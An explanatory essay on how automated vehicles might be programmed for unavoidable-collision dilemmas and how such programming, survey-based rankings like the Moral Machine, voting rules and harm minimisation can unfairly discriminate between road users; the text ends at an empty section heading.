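# Moral Dilemma Programming in Automated Vehicles and Unfair Discrimination Between Road Users

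## Unavoidable collisions, risk and unfair discrimination

An automated vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving for at least part of a journey, with no human watching the road. Suppose an AV is travelling at 30 mph in the right-hand lane of a one-way street, with a cyclist in the left-hand lane, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry eight metres ahead. Stopping from 30 mph takes about 13 metres of hard braking, so if the AV brakes hard but stays in its lane, it will hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph. If it swerves, it will hit the cyclist. This is a dilemma, a situation in which the vehicle will harm someone whatever it does and its manoeuvre determines who is harmed.

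A human driver facing an unavoidable collision has well under a second to respond and acts on reflex. An AV's response comes from software that engineers wrote or trained long before the journey, when they had time to think about whom the vehicle should hit. Moral dilemma programming means building an answer to that question into the vehicle. A whole fleet would then apply the same answer in every similar case, so even a slight preference for one kind of person over another could add up to a pattern of injuries.

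### From detection to steering

The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists four steps the software completes before the steering wheel turns: perception, classification, prediction and path planning. In the example, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect two objects and track their positions and speeds. The software classifies one as a pedestrian and the other as a cyclist. It can get this wrong, since shop mannequins and pictures of people in advertisements are hard to tell from real people. It then predicts that the pedestrian may freeze or jump back and that the cyclist will probably ride on. Finally, the motion planner compares possible paths and speeds and picks one, and the controls carry it out.

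Some companies no longer write a separate program for each job. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to a few large learned models, with a separate safety layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla goes further and trains a single neural network that turns sensor data into control commands.

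Developers can build a value judgement into the planning step as an explicit rule, such as "never swerve into a lane that someone else is using". If the vehicle can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving into an occupied lane, this rule means it will brake and hit the pedestrian. Anyone who reads the rule can work out who will be harmed and argue about it.

A moral choice can also enter the software as a number. Many planners use a cost function, a formula that scores each candidate path for expected injuries, delay, discomfort and so on, and choose the path with the lowest score. Engineers decide how heavily each item counts. Although a weight looks like any other setting, making an injury to a cyclist count for more than an injury to a pedestrian is a moral choice.

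A vehicle may also learn its behaviour from data, without anyone writing a rule or weight for the case. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reproduces his argument that a system trained on human driving picks up human values. This is plausible for everyday choices such as the puddle, but less convincing for dilemmas, which are rare in any driving data and in which drivers may do things they would not defend afterwards.

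Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that the company trains its software in simulation as well as by imitation, using a model called the critic that judges which driving is good and which is bad. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting rewards and penalties. Somebody still has to decide what the critic should reward. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the ethics of AVs lies in choices like this, about the objectives and value functions that engineers give their systems, and that staged life-or-death cases distract from them.

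### Risk, harm minimisation and exposure

In the textbook version of a dilemma the outcomes are certain. A real vehicle has only estimates, and so engineers work with risk: the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would cause. Say that severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death), and that the software in the opening case arrives at these invented figures:

| Path | Person at risk | Probability | Severity | Risk |
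|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Swerve left | Cyclist | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Swerve left | Occupant of the AV | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Harm minimisation means choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm. Braking scores 0.27 and swerving 0.25, so the vehicle swerves towards the cyclist. The difference is so small that if the software put the severity of the cyclist's injuries at 0.45, swerving would score 0.28 and the vehicle would brake in its lane. Weighting one person's harm more heavily than another's can also change the choice. In general, the planner adds up *w* × *p* × *s* for everyone a path endangers, where *p* is the probability of harm, *s* its severity and *w* the weight that the designers attach to that person's harm. Plain harm minimisation sets every *w* to 1. With a weight of 1.2 for cyclists, swerving scores about 0.30,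 so the vehicle brakes and the pedestrian bears the risk.

The same calculation applies when nobody's life is in immediate danger. When an AV overtakes a cyclist while a car approaches from the other direction, it has to divide the space between them, and each extra centimetre it gives one shifts a little risk to the other. No single pass is a dilemma, but over millions of miles these small shifts in risk probably matter more than the rare emergency.

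It is also debatable whether a given collision was ever unavoidable. In January 2026 a Waymo car in California hit a child who had run out from behind a large SUV near a school. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) reports an estimate that a human driver would still have been travelling at 14 mph. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that such cases should be judged by how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks of the place before the child appeared, rather than from the moment the child appeared. The opening example supports this view, because at 20 mph the vehicle would have stopped in just under six metres and hit nobody. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that street design can also help,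 since a physically protected cycle lane removes the choice between hitting a cyclist and hitting an oncoming car. Lower speeds and better streets would make dilemmas rarer but would not eliminate them, and the planner would still distribute the remaining risk.

Measuring how that risk is distributed requires counting injuries by road-user group, with people grouped by how they travel (occupants, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists) or by a trait such as age or disability. Raw counts mislead because groups differ in exposure, or how much they use the road. If pedestrians suffer 10 injuries in a million hours on the street and cyclists suffer 5 in a hundred thousand hours, cyclists have half as many injuries but five times the risk per hour.

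Companies usually count exposure in vehicle miles. Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how many people walked or cycled near the cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles in California without a passenger, and on those trips only people outside the vehicle are at risk of injury.

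### When a difference becomes discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a personal characteristic, such as age, sex, ethnicity, health or social status, or because they belong to a group. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of her ethnicity discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that names no group but puts one at an unjustified disadvantage. An office that requires a driving licence for a desk job discriminates indirectly against people whose eyesight bars them from driving, because the job involves no driving. A bus company may require its drivers to have a licence, even though this puts the same people at a disadvantage, because the work justifies it.

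An AV that gave less weight to older pedestrians' injuries would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot because it can occur without anyone intending it. The bioethicist Peter Singer told The Wall Street Journal that biased training data and the way cameras register images make some AI systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. Such software contains no instruction about skin colour, but the vehicle brakes later when it takes longer to detect someone.

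Treating road users differently is often fair. An AV that slows down beside a playground treats children differently from adults, but few people would object, because children are more likely to run into the road and slowing down delays everyone else by a few seconds. Identical treatment can also leave people very unequally protected. If an AV kept the same gap from a cyclist as from a car, the cyclist would be in more danger because they have no bodywork to absorb a blow. For this reason, a European Commission expert group accepted in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) that AVs may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as others. Both groups are vulnerable road users, a term for people without a vehicle body to protect them and for those more easily hurt, such as children and older people.

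A difference in treatment is unfair when nothing adequately justifies the loss to the people it disadvantages. The trait that triggered it may have no bearing on safety, or another design might have delivered the same benefit without burdening them. It also matters who benefits, because a passenger chooses the ride and gains from it, while a pedestrian endangered by it does neither. People can reasonably disagree about how much each of these considerations should count, and about whether saving more people overall can justify a heavier burden on a few.

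### From trolleys to cars

The debate's central example comes from moral philosophy. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people on one track towards one person on another. In papers of 1976 and 1985, Judith Jarvis Thomson varied the case to find out why killing one to save five seems permissible in some versions and wrong in others. In one version, a bystander must decide whether to throw a switch. Neither philosopher was writing about vehicle design, but in the 2010s writers on AVs replaced the bystander with the car's software, and surveys such as the Moral Machine, an online project at MIT, collected the public's judgments. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* calls the belief that answers to such cases can tell engineers how to program a car "Trolley Optimism".

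### Driverless services and their developers in late 2026

When that debate began, hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. By 2 September 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, offered rides in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Hubbard reports that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September. Dolgov said in March that the company also planned to start in London and Tokyo during the year.

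Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026 and plans to expand its paid service to San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in the summer of 2025, and Ashok Elluswamy said in early 2026 that they ran with no safety driver (CEOInterviews, *Ashok Elluswamy on transportation policy*).

Developers discuss safety at length but say very little about whom their vehicles would hit. Asked in 2025 whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana replied that the company talks about "when", never "whether", its cars will be in a fatal crash, and plans for it. Streetsblog USA understood the plan to be taking vehicles out of service for retesting. None of the ten lessons Waymo published in August 2026 deals with choosing between people.

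Zoox describes its calculations more explicitly in an article reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). It estimates how many miles its robotaxis drive per collision, per injury and per death, and compares the results with those of human drivers. The estimates cover harm to anyone involved, whether inside a Zoox, in another vehicle, on foot or on a bicycle. Zoox also runs separate simulated tests of rare emergencies, especially those involving vulnerable road users, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. But the article gives no separate injury target for each group, and the overall results can improve even if outcomes for one group get worse.

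Regulators, too, have so far concentrated on the overall level of safety. The United States has no federal performance standards for AVs, so developers largely decide for themselves when a vehicle is safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

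In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, who has worked on the problem with Ford, said the industry's usual answer is that manufacturers program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. Gerdes thought this fair, but pointed out that a car in a dilemma will still behave in some way, whether someone designed the behaviour or it emerged from other rules.

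Gerdes's own proposal starts from the duty of care that traffic law already imposes. When another road user breaches that duty and creates a conflict, the AV should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without bringing anyone else into the conflict. In the opening case, if the pedestrian stepped out unlawfully, the AV would brake as hard as it could and stay out of the cyclist's lane. The pedestrian would bear the risk because of what she did, regardless of her age or sex.

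Many people would accept that reason, but it has difficulties. According to Streetsblog USA, a cyclist may legally slow down and then ride through a red light in nearly a dozen American states but not in the others, so the same conduct would shift the risk in some states and not in others. Young children also step into the road without being to blame as an adult would be, and a rule based on conduct could expose them to more than their share of the danger. Harm minimisation and a network trained on human driving would each distribute the risk differently. If the vehicle's design determines who bears the risk, which reasons for distributing it unequally are acceptable?

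## How dilemma studies turn answers into rankings of people

One way to look for acceptable reasons is to ask the public. Since 2015 researchers have shown people imaginary collisions and recorded whom they would save. They then combine thousands or millions of choices into a general finding, such as "people prefer to save the young", and some have turned such findings into rules that a vehicle could follow. Researchers make value judgements at almost every step, including steps that look purely technical.

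### The scenarios of the Moral Machine

The largest of these studies is the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors to the website made between June 2016 and December 2017. Visitors saw drawings of an AV whose brakes had failed, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and clicked on one of two outcomes. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

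The researchers built the scenarios from 20 characters, among them a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session contained 13 scenarios. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts, two for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, younger against older, higher against lower social status, fit against large, and women against men. All the scenarios also varied in which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The six contrasts and these three features gave about 26 million possible scenarios.

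Choosing the attributes was a value judgement. To test social status, Awad and colleagues had to decide who has it. In the paper's supplement they sort characters into three levels of "social value", with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. The published result for status compares only homeless people with executives. The researchers add in a footnote that the levels reflect common perceptions and that they do not endorse valuing some people above others. Still, the study showed people's jobs even to visitors who would never have asked about them before deciding whom to hit. Ethnicity, religion and disability were not among the nine attributes, so the results contain no ranking by them.

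Visitors also had to choose, and could not tell the car to ignore age or pick at random. The scenarios left no doubt about who everyone was or who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. It limits what an engineer can learn from the answers. Someone who would let an older man die to save a child from certain death might not want the car to swerve at him when the child would probably escape with bruises.

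### From clicks to a number

To separate the attributes, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each of several features influences a choice. Because the website varied the other features at random, their influence evens out over many scenarios. The researchers can then compare how often visitors spared groups that differ in the attribute of interest:

effect of age = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

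Visitors' probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than their probability of sparing the older group. In these scenarios they spared one group and killed the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The difference would be 0 if they had spared each group equally often, and 1 if they had always spared the younger group.

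This number measures how consistently people favor one group, but readers can easily mistake it for how much the attribute matters to them. A visitor who thinks a young life is worth far more than an old one will choose the younger group every time, and so will a visitor who thinks the difference is trivial and uses it only to break a tie.

The effects also depend on which pairs the researchers show. In the main data, visitors compared younger with older characters or women with men, but never matched pairs such as women with women. According to an estimate in the supplement, giving matched pairs an equal share of the data would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status, and increase those of swerving, legality and being in the car. The gap between 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course is therefore partly due to the study's design.

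The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The remaining preferences, in descending order, were for saving pedestrians who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course. The effect of status ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across countries, and the effect of being female from about 0 to 0.3. Awad and colleagues call the worldwide preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people "clear", though weaker than the preference for the young.

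They also compared each character, shown alone, with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The results form a ranking of people, with the baby first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, then doctors, athletes and executives. Below them are the large woman, the large man, the homeless person, the old man and the old woman. The dog comes next, ahead of the criminal, and the cat is last.

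### Whose preferences the ranking reflects

The study took answers from anyone who visited the website instead of drawing a sample. About 70% of the visitors who gave their details were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Older people, whom the results ranked near the bottom, were underrepresented.

The researchers tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small effect of being a pedestrian or a passenger. When they divided respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine attributes. This is good evidence that the preference for the young does not come only from young men. But reweighting assumes that a 70-year-old woman who plays an online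 game about driverless cars thinks like one who doesn't, and the data cannot show whether she does.

To calculate a worldwide average, researchers must also decide how much each country counts. Counting every visitor equally favours countries with many visitors. Giving every country the same weight makes Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting countries by population gives the largest ones most of the influence. Awad and colleagues consider each option justifiable but open to criticism, and they chose to count every visitor equally.

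The choice matters because countries differ. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories linked to France. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for saving women and fit people. Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who obey the law were about equally strong in all three clusters.

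Some of the differences track social conditions. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people. If a manufacturer tuned its vehicles to local answers, homeless pedestrians would tend to get the least protection where inequality is greatest. Even accurately recorded preferences can reflect an injustice that people have grown used to.

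### A voting rule learned from the answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went beyond describing people's preferences and proposed that vehicles could act on an aggregate of them. They argued that this could stand in for ethical principles, which ethicists have debated for centuries without agreeing. The system would apply only if the vehicle had no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

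The method has four steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes, as they do in the Moral Machine. Second, a program learns a set of weights for each voter, one for each feature of an outcome. If *x* and *z* are two outcomes described by their features, and *β* is the voter's set of weights, the model is:

P(voter prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

The expression in the brackets adds up the differences between the outcomes, each multiplied by the voter's weight for it. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns this score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely. Third, it averages the weights of all the voters. Finally, when a dilemma arises, the vehicle scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one that scores highest.

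Suppose that an AV must either stay in its lane and hit a 30-year-old, or swerve and hit a 70-year-old. Three invented voters have the following weights:

| Voter | Weight for sparing the younger person | Weight for swerving | Score for swerving | Chance of preferring the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Ben | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Carla | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 31% |
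| Average | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |

All three voters dislike swerving, but Ana and Ben care enough about age to accept it, while Carla thinks age is irrelevant. The average score for swerving is positive, so the vehicle swerves and hits the 70-year-old. It would do so in all such cases, not in 69% of them (the figure in the last row), because the rule always picks the highest score. The rule therefore consistently disadvantages older people, even though the voters were divided.

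Now suppose Ben comes to agree with Carla that age is irrelevant. The average weight for sparing the younger person falls to 0.67, and swerving still scores 0.17. The vehicle still hits the older person, although two of the three voters would now probably keep it in its lane. Averaging gives more influence to people with large weights, which the program assigns to those who answer consistently. A majority vote would have given Ben and Carla the decision. Neither method is neutral, because averaging favours strong views and majority voting favours common ones.

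Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters at the last step. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, accepts the highest-scoring option as a winner or joint winner. But this result applies after the averaging has already hidden most of the disagreement between Ana and Carla. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) names the political worry in its title. People with a minority view may be outvoted on the same question every time, and those who bear the risk may have had almost no vote.

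The choice of features can matter more than the vote. If the designers remove age from the model in the example, all three voters have a score of −0.5 for swerving, and the vehicle stays in its lane whoever is standing there. A law against using age would therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion about swerving.

The researchers built the system with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter let them predict the group's choice correctly 84% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92%. They could not run the same check on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in new cases. They could check the averaging step, a shortcut that agreed with a fuller vote among the learned models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two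 options and 95.1% of those with ten. This agreement doesn't show that the vote produces good decisions.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may have been poorly informed or answered hastily, but expect much of this noise to cancel out. Averaging a large sample does cancel random mistakes, but it preserves any prejudice that most voters share. Their other application of the method looks safer on this point. Some of the team worked with a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the problem and had a stake in it.

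### From what people prefer to what is right

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to how the purpose of the data changed. Awad had said the Moral Machine was meant to be purely descriptive, yet he and two of his Moral Machine co-authors also helped write the voting proposal. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about the change and say their work began when they realised the data could be used to automate decisions as well as understand people.

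Turning survey answers into a rule for vehicles needs an argument, because a survey can establish only what respondents prefer. Even if most people would save an executive before a homeless person, it does not follow that a vehicle should. The best argument for the voting system is that the vehicle has to do something, and a rule reflecting many people's views has more legitimacy than one a few engineers chose in private. Averaging may also remove individual moral mistakes. These are reasons to consult people, but they don't explain why people's answers should count when they conflict with equal respect for the person in the road.

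The same difficulty arises when dilemmas are used as tests. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* describes a practice of judging whether an algorithm is ethical by its performance on moral dilemmas. If the benchmark is the Moral Machine data, a high score means only that the algorithm's choices match those of the website's visitors. The idea of aggregating opinions is also not limited to cars. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists brake failure alongside setting priorities for kidney exchanges and assisting judges.

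### The charge of intrinsic unfairness

Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic (2018), in *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem*, argue that the scenarios are unfair in themselves because they assume that different people's lives have different values. Asking whether a car should kill the doctor or the homeless person treats the question as legitimate. They point out that Germany's ethics commission had already rejected such distinctions, and say that researchers should work on preventing crashes instead of choosing victims.

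They also make a technical argument. A sensor may detect how much space a group of people takes up but be unable to count them. A car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or determine who will die. To take health, profession or social rank into account, it would need access to everyone's personal records, which they compare to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They think a realistic choice is more likely to be between an obstacle the car has identified correctly and one it has misidentified or cannot identify.

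The moral objection that dilemma studies rank people is convincing for scenarios about status, sex or fitness, but not for every dilemma. Someone who would save five people rather than one may do so because they value each life equally. Choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian does not require ranking them as people either, since the passenger chose to ride and is protected by the car body. The technical objection that cars cannot detect such traits is also stronger for some traits than for others. A car would need private records to know someone's income, but it can tell a small child from an adult by sight, at least some of the time. The moral question is therefore hardest to dismiss as unrealistic when it concerns age.

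Researchers can study a prejudice without sharing it or endorsing the answers they collect. But a forced choice may produce a "preference" that respondents would reject if they had the chance, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested it by adding an option. They recruited 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble each country's population, and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the study. After they excluded a few empty responses and everyone who had failed an attention check, 2,352 people remained. Of these, 1,129 had to choose which of two groups of people an AV should kill, as in the Moral Machine, but with the groups differing in only one attribute at a time. The other 1,223 could also answer that the vehicle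 should treat both groups' lives equally.

The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. For example, 87.7% chose to save women rather than men. In the second group, 97.9% wanted the vehicle to treat men and women equally, and about 80% said the same of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Since the two groups came from the same samples, the additional option is the most likely cause of the difference.

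The equal-treatment option might have looked more attractive because it did not mention killing. So in a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray described it as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the vehicle to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two AVs should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, while the other also considered age, sex and status. The first received 89.9% of the votes.

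Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias. Nobody would conclude from this that the public wants cars to discriminate by race, so Bigman and Gray see no reason to conclude that it wants them to discriminate by sex or class.

In a reply published with the critique, Awad and colleagues agreed that the method of asking affects the answer, but defended their own method. They said visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also argued that "treat equally" is a flattering way to describe a car that could also be said to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. They noted that the more neutral wording in the second study had reduced support for equality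 by roughly 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data of their own. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. For other attributes, the most common setting favoured saving humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally. The results of the two methods clearly differed only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggested that the scenarios had revealed an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

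Both sets of data suggest that, given the option, people most often want an AV to ignore sex, fitness and status. The two sides still disagree about age. The slider results are weaker evidence than they look, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier forced choices, and people may not have moved it far. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among visitors who did move each slider, but those visitors had still started from a suggested answer. On the other side, people taking a survey may choose equality because it sounds respectable.

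Even if everyone voted for equal treatment, engineers would still have to choose a rule for when the vehicle cannot avoid hitting someone. The vehicle could stay in its lane, choose at random or minimise the number of people harmed, and all three rules ignore sex and age.

### Occupants against pedestrians

Choosing between people inside and outside the vehicle involves road-user groups but requires no judgement about personal traits. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) studied this conflict in six online surveys of Americans, paid 25 cents each. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

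The answers changed when participants thought about buying the car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a relative. Even with a relative in the car, they rated sacrificing the passengers to minimise casualties as more moral than not. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each type of AV on a scale that ran up to 100, the median was 50 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming the car. An AV that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

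Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties but each person is tempted to ride in one that protects them. A government could remove the temptation by requiring all AVs to minimise casualties. Participants also disliked this idea, and in the sixth survey the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warned that a rule intended to save lives could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology, but cautioned that these were early opinions on a new subject.

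These surveys bear on discrimination in two ways. First, the same participants gave different answers about what was moral, what others should drive, what they would buy and what the law should require, so a designer who wants to follow public preference has to choose among them. Second, if manufacturers follow their customers' preferences, vehicles will favour occupants, and pedestrians cannot influence manufacturers by refusing to buy. Robotaxis reduce this pressure somewhat because passengers do not choose the software, but operators still depend on passengers feeling safe.

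### Assigning a value of life in a driving simulator

Clicking on a drawing is very different from driving, so some researchers have used virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put participants in control of a virtual car with two obstacles ahead. The obstacles were random combinations of objects, animals or people, and participants had to decide which one to hit.

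The researchers then looked for a single "value of life" scale that would explain the choices. In a model of this kind, each obstacle receives a value *v*, and the probability of sparing *a* rather than *b* depends on the difference between the two values:

P(spare *a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*ₐ − *v*_b))

If a person has a value of 2 and a dog has a value of 0, for example, the model predicts that drivers will spare the person 88% of the time. If both have the same value, it predicts 50%. The program adjusts the values until the predictions fit the observed choices as closely as possible.

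In *ECEM 2017* (2017), a collection of conference abstracts, Gordon Pipa, who co-wrote the study, reports that these simple models described the participants' behaviour well. Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent, which Pipa takes as an argument for letting algorithms decide. This is certainly a reason not to treat a driver's reflexes as a moral standard, but an algorithm that decides consistently can still be unfair.

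The model's fitted values also don't justify the phrase "value of life". They summarise which way people steered when they had to hit something. A participant may spare a child because children are vulnerable or because hitting one would be especially distressing, and neither reason implies that an adult's life is worth less. If an engineer copied the fitted values into a planner, the planner would use them as personal weights, *w*, which are all 1 in plain harm minimisation.

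In a commentary on the study, the philosopher Keeling (2017) objected to its approach to programming cars. By his summary, the researchers reasoned that because moral judgements depend on context, there is good reason to program AVs to match the judgements people make in the same context. This conclusion does not follow without a further reason to think those judgements are right. The researchers replied in *Response* (2018) that they considered the study a contribution to the discussion about ethical decision-making in AVs.

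Virtual reality makes the experience more vivid but may not change people's choices much. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared six versions of the task, which differed in abstraction, use of virtual reality and time allowed, and found similar moral decisions in all of them. Together with Bigman and Gray's results, this suggests that the options people are given matter more than how realistic the scene looks.

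### What the researchers say the data are for

In the 2018 Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should not necessarily follow public opinion or treat the data as the final word on it, and in an earlier manuscript they hope that governments will hold inclusive public consultations. They argue for collecting the data because ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the result and refused to use AVs. For instance, a government that gives children no special priority should expect a backlash when an AV kills a child, and should be ready to explain its decision. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* likewise presents this research as a way to help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars.

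This defence of the surveys is sound, but it fits the voting system less well because that system uses the averaged answers to select the victim. The 2018 paper also sometimes goes beyond advice, for example by proposing the preference for the young as one of three "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics. A regulator who wants to know what will cause outrage also needs questions that let people reject a distinction altogether, because without them the regulator may prepare for a demand the public never made.

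Researchers have recently begun to change the questions. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* reviews the growing number of simulator studies and their methodological problems. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations instead of sacrificial dilemmas to study how people judge the agent, the deed and its consequences. It argues that researchers have neglected everyday situations such as approaching a junction, changing lanes or merging, even though these make up much of real driving. Answers about how a vehicle should behave in such situations would be more useful to an engineer than a ranking of victims, because these situations arise on every journey and handling them doesn't require deciding whose life is worth more.

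## How minimising harm can disadvantage a group without naming it

Harm minimisation can rank people even though it gives everyone's injuries the same weight. The rule requires an estimate of how badly a collision would injure each person, and the same collision injures some people far more than others.

As a formula, the total expected harm of a manoeuvre *m* is:

H(*m*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*m*) × *s*ᵢ(*m*)

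Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that person *i* suffers a collision, and *s*ᵢ is how severe their injuries would be. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an equivalent formula that adds up the possible outcomes of each path. Goodall considers the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part to calculate, and severity the hardest part morally.

Engineers must first choose how to measure the severity of a crash. Goodall points out that if they used insurers' damage estimates in dollars, an AV that had to hit one of two vehicles would hit the less expensive one, which is more likely to belong to someone poor. If they counted injuries instead, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, so the people hit would be those who had paid for protection.

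### Injury risk by age and type of road user

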